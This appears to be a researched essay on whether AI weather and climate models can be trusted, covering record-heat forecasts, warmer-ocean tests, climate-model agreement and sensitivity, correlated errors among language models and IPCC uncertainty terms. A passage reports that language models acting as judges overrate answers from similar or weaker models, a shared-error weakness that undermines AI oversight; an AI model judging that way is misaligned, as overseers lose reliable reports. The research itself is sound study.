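HRES missed the fewest records, but it also forecast one and a half times as many as occurred. Zhang's team had scored only the occasions when a record fell, which ignores false alarms and so favours a model that forecasts records too often. Biegert and colleagues also tried a score that penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, and HRES came last on it at longer ranges. When they adjusted for each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few records, the models contained roughly the same information about extremes. The best model therefore depends partly on the user. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres, for example, may prefer several false alarms to one missed heatwave.

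Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because a model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it can reach extremes that an average would smooth away. They compared ensemble forecasts of record heat instead. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast. The AI probabilities were also well calibrated, while records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the physical ensemble implied.

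That result is strong evidence against the claim that AI models cannot forecast records, but it covers one variable in one year. It also depends on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts are scored against. ECMWF's operational analysis for 2022 contains 795,818 heat records, counting each grid point and time separately, and ERA5 contains 622,799. Only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the physical ensemble predicted the occurrence of records three days ahead better than the two AI models did. When scored against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, although they missed about half of the records. Wessel and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out problems beyond the range of the training data.

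This can be reconciled with the hurricane experiment. A record for London in July can be well within the range of heat in the network's training data for Madrid, and FourCastNet also transferred some skill between oceans. Sun and colleagues' hardest test removed strong storms from the whole world, so the network had no other region to transfer skill from.

AI models can forecast a cyclone's position more skilfully than its wind speed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but both it and GenCast underestimated their peak speed. The developers first trained both models on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and later on a more detailed dataset.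 Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that ERA5's influence persists despite the later training. An emergency planner could reasonably trust such a model on where a storm will land and still want a physical model's estimate of the wind speed.

### Simulating a warmer climate

Climate change gradually moves the whole atmosphere outside the range of the training data. Landsberg (2025) found in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* that AI weather and climate models already simulate northern winters over land as too cold, with temperatures resembling those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the weather model, the error was largest for the hottest temperatures.

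For projections, developers also lack data to train on. As Collins told Tandon, "climate represents a future for which we do not have data." One way to test a learned simulator without such data is to give it warmer oceans and compare its response with what scientists expect from physics. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIMIP Phase 1*, the first organised comparison of AI climate models. Its design follows a series of comparisons that climate modellers began in 1989.

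Six groups entered eight models. The groups had to train them on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The organisers then supplied the measured sea temperatures up to 2024 and had each model simulate the atmosphere above. The models did not receive carbon dioxide levels. Carbon dioxide rises so steadily that a network can use it to tell the date and memorise when past events, such as a large El Niño, took place.

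Most of the AI models simulated the historical climate with smaller average errors than the physical model in the comparison, which came from the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. The comparison favoured the AI models, because they had trained on the dataset that the organisers used to score them. The AI models reproduced the effects of El Niño well, but most underestimated the warming trend to some degree.

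The organisers then raised all sea temperatures by 2°C, and in a second test by 4°C. In physical models, the land consistently warms more than the sea. Warmer, moister air over the ocean carries more heat upwards, and high-altitude winds spread that heat over both land and sea. The drier air over land cools faster with height, so the ground has to warm more to match the warming above. ERA5 also shows strong warming over land, so the training data contained the pattern.

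| Model | Built from | Sea-temperature input over land | Response over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Physical equations and networks | Combined with land data | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Networks | Filled in from nearby sea, and raised with it | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Networks | A constant | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Networks | Replaced by land values | Cools |
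| cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Networks | A constant | Cools |

In three of the models, then, the land cooled when the oceans warmed. The table leaves out the eighth model, a coarser version of NeuralGCM. Nobody has measured a world with oceans 4°C warmer, so the best available check is agreement with a physical model. Small disagreements could come from errors in the physical model, but land that cools as the oceans warm is a large disagreement.

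In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) ran a similar test on earlier versions of three of these models, with more mixed results. In all three, global rainfall increased by roughly 3% per degree of warming, as it does in physical models. This surprised them, but the networks may have learned from today's weather that warm air holds more moisture and that moist air produces more rain. In the tropics, however, they found errors that seemed to cancel. Heavy rain began at too low a humidity in the warmer climate, but rain in the most humid air increased too little.

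Schmidt attributes the failures to networks learning correlations rather than physics. The weather a few hours from now usually resembles the weather now, so a network learns to rely on persistence. If someone suddenly warms the ocean, the network may keep predicting the old temperatures when a physical model would warm up. Schmidt heard a proposal at a workshop to train networks on physical-model runs with sudden, almost random changes in ocean temperature. Such runs would be unrealistic, but persistence would no longer be a good guide in them.

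Simulations from physical models can also supply the missing climates. *ACE2-SOM* (Clark, 2024) coupled a version of ACE2 to a simple ocean model and trained it on a physical model's simulations with different amounts of carbon dioxide. The combined model accurately reproduced the physical model's temperature and rainfall responses. But when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, it moved towards the new climate unrealistically fast and violated conservation of energy.

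### Tracing an error to its source

Physical climate models also make large errors, including some described in the previous section. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues argue in *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* that scientists trust these models partly because modellers can sometimes trace an error to a component, such as the formula for clouds, and improve it. Since the modellers know what was wrong, they have a reason to expect the improvement to last.

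O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish this component-level understanding from two weaker kinds. Forecast scores provide instrumental understanding, which is knowing how well a model performed on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing which inputs affected an output. Researchers get it from explanation methods, which can, for example, highlight the parts of the ocean that most affected a network's prediction. These methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and even a correct explanation doesn't show how the network turned the input into the output. Most trained networks have no component for clouds that a modeller could remove and repair.

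O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that such understanding is only partial even for physical models. They add that developers can build some of it into networks, for instance with layers that force the output to conserve energy.

NeuralGCM keeps the physical equations for large-scale air movement and uses neural networks for the rest, such as clouds and rainfall. Zhang and Merlis suggest that it warms the land correctly because of these equations, since the expected pattern depends on how air moves heat at high altitude, though they add that its training method may be responsible instead. In their test, it still warmed the poles too little and cooled the stratosphere too much. Schmidt reports that hybrid models in general have developed more slowly than expected, partly because the learned components sometimes crash or produce nonsense.

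DLESyM is a problem for the argument because it passed the land-warming test without any physical equations. The test may have helped it by also raising its sea-temperature input over land, since DLESyM's design discourages the network from using those values but does not prevent it. Henn and colleagues found that such differences in input could not explain the results on their own. For example, ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM both combined sea temperatures with land values but produced opposite results over land. Henn and colleagues suspect that the design of the networks also matters but cannot say which part of it. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe this difficulty, in which a comparison reveals an error but not its cause.

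Researchers can also look for causes by changing the training and observing the effect. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data and showed that the model needed those examples. Henn and colleagues think ACE2.1 underestimated past warming because its developers had to leave out carbon dioxide. A similar version that included it had captured the trend. Such experiments can identify a fault in the training data, which developers can then correct, but they are less helpful for a climate that no dataset covers.

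Rathkopf defends the opaque weather system SEEDS by arguing that a good workflow makes such understanding unnecessary, and the same argument could be made for GenCast's ensembles. But both systems reduce the influence of physically impossible forecasts without removing them, so they offer no protection against an error that every ensemble member shares. In the AI climate comparison, each model produced five simulations, and for most models the differences among the five were small compared with the errors they shared. If a model wrongly cools the land, averaging more of its runs would make the result more precise without correcting that error.

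Screening can work if scientists know enough about the right answer. They knew enough about land warming to flag three models, but that knowledge does not let them predict how much rain a particular region will get in a warmer world, which is the kind of question they would want a simulator to answer.

### From next week to 2090

A good forecasting record is stronger evidence for a physical model's climate projections than for a learned simulator's. A physical model's daily forecasts test equations for the movement of air and heat that will still hold in 2090, although its cloud formulas may not. A learned simulator's forecasts test patterns it found in the weather since 1979, and some of those patterns will change. Some AI climate models matched the past better than a physical model did, but then simulated cooling over land as the oceans warmed. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather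 to climate* (2026) calls historical performance a "necessary but insufficient test" of a climate model's credibility.

The track record of AI weather models is a good reason to rely on them for next week's weather, provided that record covers the variable and the kind of event being forecast. The record also needs to be updated as developers retrain the models and the climate warms. ECMWF runs a physical model alongside its AI system, which gives forecasters another forecast to consult for rare events, where the AI system has few past forecasts to judge by.

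Doug McNeall, who leads the science of data-driven climate modelling at the UK Met Office, told Tandon that a promising route to projections for 2090 is to use AI to imitate or speed up physical models. As Schmidt notes, researchers can check the imitation by running the original, so they can build a track record for it without waiting to see what the climate does. That record shows only how well the imitation matches the physical model, whose errors it inherits. But an accurate imitation that needs less computing power lets scientists explore many more emissions paths and rare events than they could with the physical model.

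## What agreement counts for: climate models that ran too hot and language models that err alike

Averaging more runs of one model does not correct its errors. Consulting several models might do better, because one model's mistake could stand out against the rest, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. Climate scientists have long treated agreement between models as a reason for confidence, and people now ask several language models the same question for much the same reason.

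### Climate models that ran too hot

Every few years, modelling centres around the world run the same experiments on their own climate models and publish the results as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. The sixth round, CMIP6, supplied simulations for the IPCC's 2021 report. One of the experiments gives each model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

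The CMIP6 models' sensitivities ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C, the widest range of any generation since the 1990s. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues report in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) that 18% of the models exceeded 5°C and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. Clouds are the most likely reason. If warming thins the low clouds that reflect sunlight, the planet absorbs more energy and warms further, so adjusting a model's cloud formulas can change its sensitivity considerably.

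The comparison itself could not show whether these "hot models" were wrong, and most of the hottest came from highly respected groups. The evidence against them was that many reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that the ones researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it.

### What three lines of evidence allowed

A team of 25 scientists was meanwhile estimating climate sensitivity without counting the models' own values as votes. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, used three kinds of evidence:

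- how clouds, water vapour, ice and other parts of the climate change the planet's energy balance as it warms, based on modern observations and detailed studies of each process;
- how much the world has warmed since the nineteenth century, compared with the drivers of that warming;
- past climates, mainly the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

They calculated how probable each kind of evidence would be at each possible sensitivity. They multiplied these probabilities together and combined them with a starting assumption to get a probability for each value. This gave a 66% chance that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9°C and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7°C. None of the three kinds of evidence fits easily with a value below 2°C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C is how much the world cooled in the ice age.

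Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the three kinds of evidence have independent errors. As one check, Sherwood and colleagues repeated the calculation, leaving out one kind of evidence at a time.

| Evidence used | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without studies of processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without warming since the nineteenth century | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
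| Without past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |

The lower limit on climate sensitivity hardly changes when any one kind of evidence is left out, so the case against a low sensitivity does not rest on a single kind. The upper limit depends heavily on evidence from past climates.

Sherwood and colleagues also looked for mistakes that could push two of the estimates in the same direction. Some mistakes, such as misjudging the effect of airborne particles, would probably push the estimates from recent warming and the dusty ice age in opposite directions. But they found one worrying exception in the mismatch between models and measurements in the tropical Pacific. If the measured pattern of warming there is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the estimates from processes and from recent warming are probably both too high. When they allowed for this shared error in a simplified calculation from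 those two kinds of evidence, the 90% range widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

This evidence made the hot models improbable but did not rule them out. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *The latest global climate models present challenges for generating climate projections* counted 17 CMIP6 models above the 66% range, 12 of them above the 90% range. All 17 were below 5.7°C, the highest upper limit that Sherwood and colleagues reached under assumptions they considered plausible. Record warmth since 2023 has also revived the argument that the hot models were right.

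### The end of equal votes

Earlier IPCC reports mostly took the average of the models as the best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty. Climate scientists call this model democracy, because it weights every model equally. They knew the models were not truly independent but had found no generally better method. According to Hausfather and colleagues, the results were reasonable largely because the models' spread of sensitivities happened to match the range that other evidence supported. The spread of sensitivities in the CMIP6 models no longer matched that range.

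The IPCC's 2021 report put climate sensitivity at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Its previous report had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate. RealClimate (2021) compared 50 CMIP6 models with the new ranges and found 40 within the very likely range but only 23 within the likely one.

*Future Global Climate*, a chapter of that IPCC report, describes the first IPCC projections of global temperature to explicitly combine model simulations with other evidence. The IPCC averaged two sets of results. One came from three studies that gave more weight to CMIP6 models that had matched past warming. The other came from an emulator, a very simple climate model that the IPCC adjusted to match its own estimates of sensitivity. Depending on the emissions path, the combined projections show 0.2 to 0.7°C less warming by 2100 than the plain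 average of the CMIP6 models.

This solved the problem for global temperature, but anyone studying rainfall or heatwaves in one region still had to use the raw models. In 2022, Hausfather and colleagues advised these users in *Nature* to stop relying on the plain average and offered two alternatives. One is to keep only the models whose transient response, the warming when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled, is between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This drops about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections.

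The other alternative is to look at each model's results at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, whenever the model reaches it. This keeps every model, including those that are too sensitive but simulate a region's rainfall well. Users then need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2°C. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%, so they also recommend keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

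### Why models agree for bad reasons

Writing a climate model takes many years, so a new modelling centre often starts from an existing program, and established centres borrow components from one another. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same centre, or with shared components, tended to fall close together. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman repeated the analysis in 2013 and found that most models in the next generation also closely resembled their own predecessors.

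Kuma and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used published descriptions to trace the code ancestry of 167 models and found 12 main families. Giving equal weight to each family rather than each model narrowed the gap in sensitivity between CMIP6 and the previous round. Some of the apparent shift towards higher sensitivity therefore came from counting related models separately.

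Models that share no code can still have the same errors. Their grids are all too coarse to represent small clouds. Modellers also know how much the world has warmed. Sherwood and colleagues warn that modellers might have chosen settings for reflective particles that reproduce this warming, or discarded plausible models because their sensitivity fell outside the accepted range. If so, the models would agree with one another and with the record partly because modellers had removed those that did not.

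### How many independent models a set is worth

Statisticians can express the information lost to shared errors as an effective number of models. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, each model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. When r is 0, one model's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, the errors always move together.

The variance of the average error has n terms for the individual models and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

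variance of the average = (s²/n²) × [n + n(n − 1)r] = s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If m models had fully independent errors, the variance of their average would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be just as accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty models with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 30 / 9.7, or about 3.1 independent models. Adding 270 more of the same kind raises this only to 3.3. However many models there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

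*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a version of this set-up for language models, in which each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the individual parts but not the shared part, which explains the limit.

The formula uses the correlation between the models' errors, not between their answers. Two excellent models will give similar answers because both are right. Nobody can measure the errors of climate projections for 2090 yet, so the 0.3 in this example is illustrative. Any real estimate has to come from the models' errors about the present or the past.

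### Does agreement confirm anything?

Philosophers disagree about how much agreement among climate models supports a projection. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement would make a projection likely to be true, or at least justify more confidence in it, and found no good argument that the models of the time met them. Modelling centres contribute whatever models they have, and nobody designs the set to cover every reasonable way to build a model, so the true outcome may fall outside what they project.

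Elisabeth Lloyd takes a more favourable view of agreement between models. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), Lloyd points out that climate models differ in many respects but share a causal core, the effect of greenhouse gases on the energy balance. Lloyd holds that when differently built models with this core all reproduce the observed warming, and separate evidence supports their other parts, their agreement supports the core. On this view, some of what the models share is a reason for trust, because it is well-tested physics.

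Lloyd's argument convincingly supports the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet. It gives little support to estimates of how much, because the amount of warming depends on clouds, where the models' shared parts are weakest. Parker's doubts apply most strongly to those estimates, and the models that ran too hot confirmed them.

Parker later described two ways in which agreement could count as evidence. One resembles the reasoning behind juries. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a large majority is very probably right. Shared code undermines this reasoning. The other comes from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who argues that a second result adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the first. Suppose that a thermometer record shows warming, and a critic blames the growth of cities around the weather stations. A second record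 from similar stations would not rule out that explanation, but ship measurements that also show warming would. Winsberg applies this account to climate science and concludes that diverse kinds of evidence matter more than additional models.

The effective-number formula supports this conclusion. Thirty models with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, and adding more models of the same kind can never raise that number above 3.3. Adding a single equally accurate estimate whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it from 3.1 to 4.1. Studies of the ice age gave Sherwood and colleagues something close to such an estimate, because a mistake in reading ancient ice and sediments is unlikely to match a mistake in a cloud formula.

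### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Researchers can measure shared errors much more easily in language models, because they can give the models thousands of questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured such errors in two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

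When two models in the larger collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller collection, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, design.

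Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because people who write multiple-choice tests include wrong answers that look right, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models seem to err together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement they would expect by chance:

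similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement here uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

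Both teams also found bias when one language model marks another's answers. Developers often use models this way, and similar systems now review AI-written research. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. The judges favoured similar models even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

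### How much agreement is left

Agreement between models with shared errors is still some evidence that their answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and they picked among wrong answers at random, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If both were instead wrong on 12% of questions (an error correlation of r = 0.5) and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an answer they agreed on would be right 91% of the time. That is better than either model alone, but an agreed answer would be more than four times as likely to be wrong as it would be with independent models.

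Studies from 2026 report correlations that can be used directly in the effective-number formula. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers on a mixed set of questions and a harder set. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on making rough numerical estimates. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

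| Task | Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed test questions | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Harder test questions | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 15 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Yes-or-no forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The models tend to err by more on very large or very small quantities. Adjusting for this lowers the correlation for numerical estimates to 0.69, which gives an effective number of 1.4. An audit of the answer key found probable mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, too few to explain most of the shared error.

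Spiro's figure needs more caution, because measuring every forecast against the same yes-or-no outcome raises the correlation by itself. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss. But this effect also raises the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites between human forecasters, so the models do seem unusually alike. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault.

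*Hidden Clones* (2026) used another method and reached a similar result for models that answer questions about images. Together, 17 of them were worth fewer than three independent voters.

Taking a vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

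### When every model is wrong

An average correlation also doesn't measure how often all the models fail at once, which a user would want to know. Chen proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine this.

For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two have a correlation of zero, so the effective number is three. At least two patterns of error meet these conditions. In the first, either no model is wrong or exactly two are, with the four possible cases equally common, so all three are never wrong together. In the second, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, again with four equally common cases, so all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions.

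Chen measured joint failure directly in 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1%. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. Multiple-choice questions can hide such failures because some model in a large group will often guess the right option, but scientific questions seldom come with a list of possible answers.

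If all the models are wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 94.8%.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 70 language models respond to requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests and compared them using software that converts each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82%, and some shared whole phrases.

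Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of randomly paired responses as a reference, but most such pairs answer different requests and are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and 20 to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

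Neither study collected responses from people, so neither can show whether language models vary less than humans would. Both also concern similarity rather than error, so they are weaker evidence about scientific conclusions than the test results are. They still suggest that asking several models for possible explanations of a finding may produce fewer distinct ideas than the number of models implies.

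### Where the shared errors come from

Developers train most language models on large, overlapping parts of the public internet. If a mistaken claim is common there, many models will learn it. Spiro found that the models' errors varied across subjects in a similar pattern to those human forecasters made before ChatGPT appeared. He suggests that the models picked up these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five subjects, so it is weak evidence. If Spiro is right, though, a human reviewer may also miss some of the errors that the models share.

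Similar methods are another source of shared errors. Most developers use the same basic network design and then train the model further on human ratings or examples of good answers. Goel and colleagues found that models became more similar as accuracy rose, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the network design may not be enough to make models more diverse.

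Developers also train models on one another's output, so a new model may learn from millions of answers written by an older one, including the mistakes in them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives this as one reason buying models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, and adds that companies test their models on the same public benchmarks. Developers who fix only the errors these benchmarks reveal will leave the same errors unfixed.

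Outsiders can often trace the ancestry of a climate model from published descriptions, as Kuma and colleagues did. This is much harder for commercial language models. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

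### What would count as an independent check

The easiest approach is to ask one model the same question many times. In the study of numerical estimates, one model's repeated answers scattered almost independently around its average for that question. Averaging them therefore removes the scatter but leaves the model's typical error on the question, much of which other models share.

Using models from different companies helps a little. On Chen's mixed questions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company, which limits the effective number of independent models to 1.9. Across companies the correlation was 0.46, which raises the limit to 2.2. *Hidden Clones* found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.67 within companies and 0.53 across them. The study of small models found no clear difference.

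Choosing models because their errors differ works better than choosing them by brand. Chen found that groups of equally good models gave better combined answers when their errors were less similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment with AI-written software in which a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes.

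Different methods and new evidence should help more, for the same reason that ice-age evidence helped with climate sensitivity. Suppose five language models read mostly the same published trials of a drug and all conclude that it works. If those trials excluded patients who dropped out, all five models may be wrong, and a sixth is unlikely to reveal the error. Reanalyzing the original patient records or running a new trial could reveal it. Either check could also contradict the five models, as Schupbach's account requires. The comparisons of language models reported here did not directly test whether such checks help more, because they combined models' answers without adding new measurements.

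AI developers have one advantage over climate modellers, which is that they can measure how often their models fail together on thousands of questions and repeat the measurement for each new model. But the correlations in the table range from 0.38 to 0.83 depending on the task, so a correlation measured on test questions may be badly wrong for a question with no known answer.

For questions of that kind, Sherwood and colleagues' procedure is more useful than any single correlation. They listed the assumptions their kinds of evidence shared, worked out which way an error in each assumption would push the result, then removed each kind of evidence in turn and recalculated the answer. A team that combines conclusions from several AI systems could do the same with the papers, data and instructions those systems shared.

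## How the IPCC states confidence and likelihood

Sherwood and colleagues could give probabilities for climate sensitivity because each of their three kinds of evidence yielded numbers. Many findings in an IPCC report lack such numbers, but its hundreds of authors, who come from different fields, still have to say how sure they are in a way that readers can compare. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. IPCC authors still use both.

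### The two scales

Confidence is a judgement, expressed in words, of whether a finding is valid. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose a confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Stronger evidence and closer agreement go with higher confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could give different levels to the same pair of ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat confidence as a probability.

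Likelihood is a probability. Authors can estimate it from statistics, model runs or expert judgement. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
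| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who know more can give exact figures instead. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

The choice of scale depends on how much scientists know. If they understand a process poorly, authors report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, authors add a level of confidence where they can. Authors normally use a likelihood term only when confidence is high or very high, and they then don't need to state the confidence level. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as a fact.

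Whichever scale they use, authors must write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and explains how they judged it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that group discussion tends to make people converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

### One finding, step by step

The authors of the 2021 report followed the same procedure, which the IPCC shows there as a diagram. Their finding on climate sensitivity illustrates the steps:

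1. **Evidence.** The authors drew on the three kinds of evidence that Sherwood and colleagues had combined. Several independent lines of good evidence count as robust.
2. **Agreement.** The different lines all supported values around 3°C.
3. **Likelihood.** The evidence was good enough for probabilities, so the authors gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.
4. **Confidence.** They had high confidence in the likely range and in the lower end of the very likely range, but only medium confidence in the upper end.

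The two ends probably differ because the upper limit depends heavily on evidence from past climates, while the lower limit does not depend on any one kind of evidence.

For other findings, the IPCC gave a confidence level but no probability. For example, the IPCC (2021) reported low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones. At the other extreme, it stated as fact that humans have warmed the planet. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* contrasts this with 2013, when the IPCC was more than 95% sure that human activity was the dominant cause of recent warming. The IPCC did become more certain between the two reports, but the comparison exaggerates the increase, because "humans have warmed the planet" is a weaker claim than "humans were the dominant cause".

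### What readers take the terms to mean

A shared vocabulary helps only if readers understand it as the authors do. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* with 223 volunteers, mostly students, from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

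One group saw only the sentences, while a second could also open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The share of best estimates that fell outside the official ranges was 53% without numbers in the text and 41% with them.

| Term | Official range | Median estimate, no numbers in text | Median estimate, numbers in text |
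|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the IPCC's likelihood terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table that defines the terms helped only a little, and that table is normally the only help a conscientious reader of an IPCC report has.

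Some of the confusion over the negative terms may come from the sentences they appeared in. To use each term equally often, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the sentences, including all three that used "unlikely". One became a statement that it is unlikely that there has not been significant warming caused by humans, which is hard to follow however readers interpret "unlikely".

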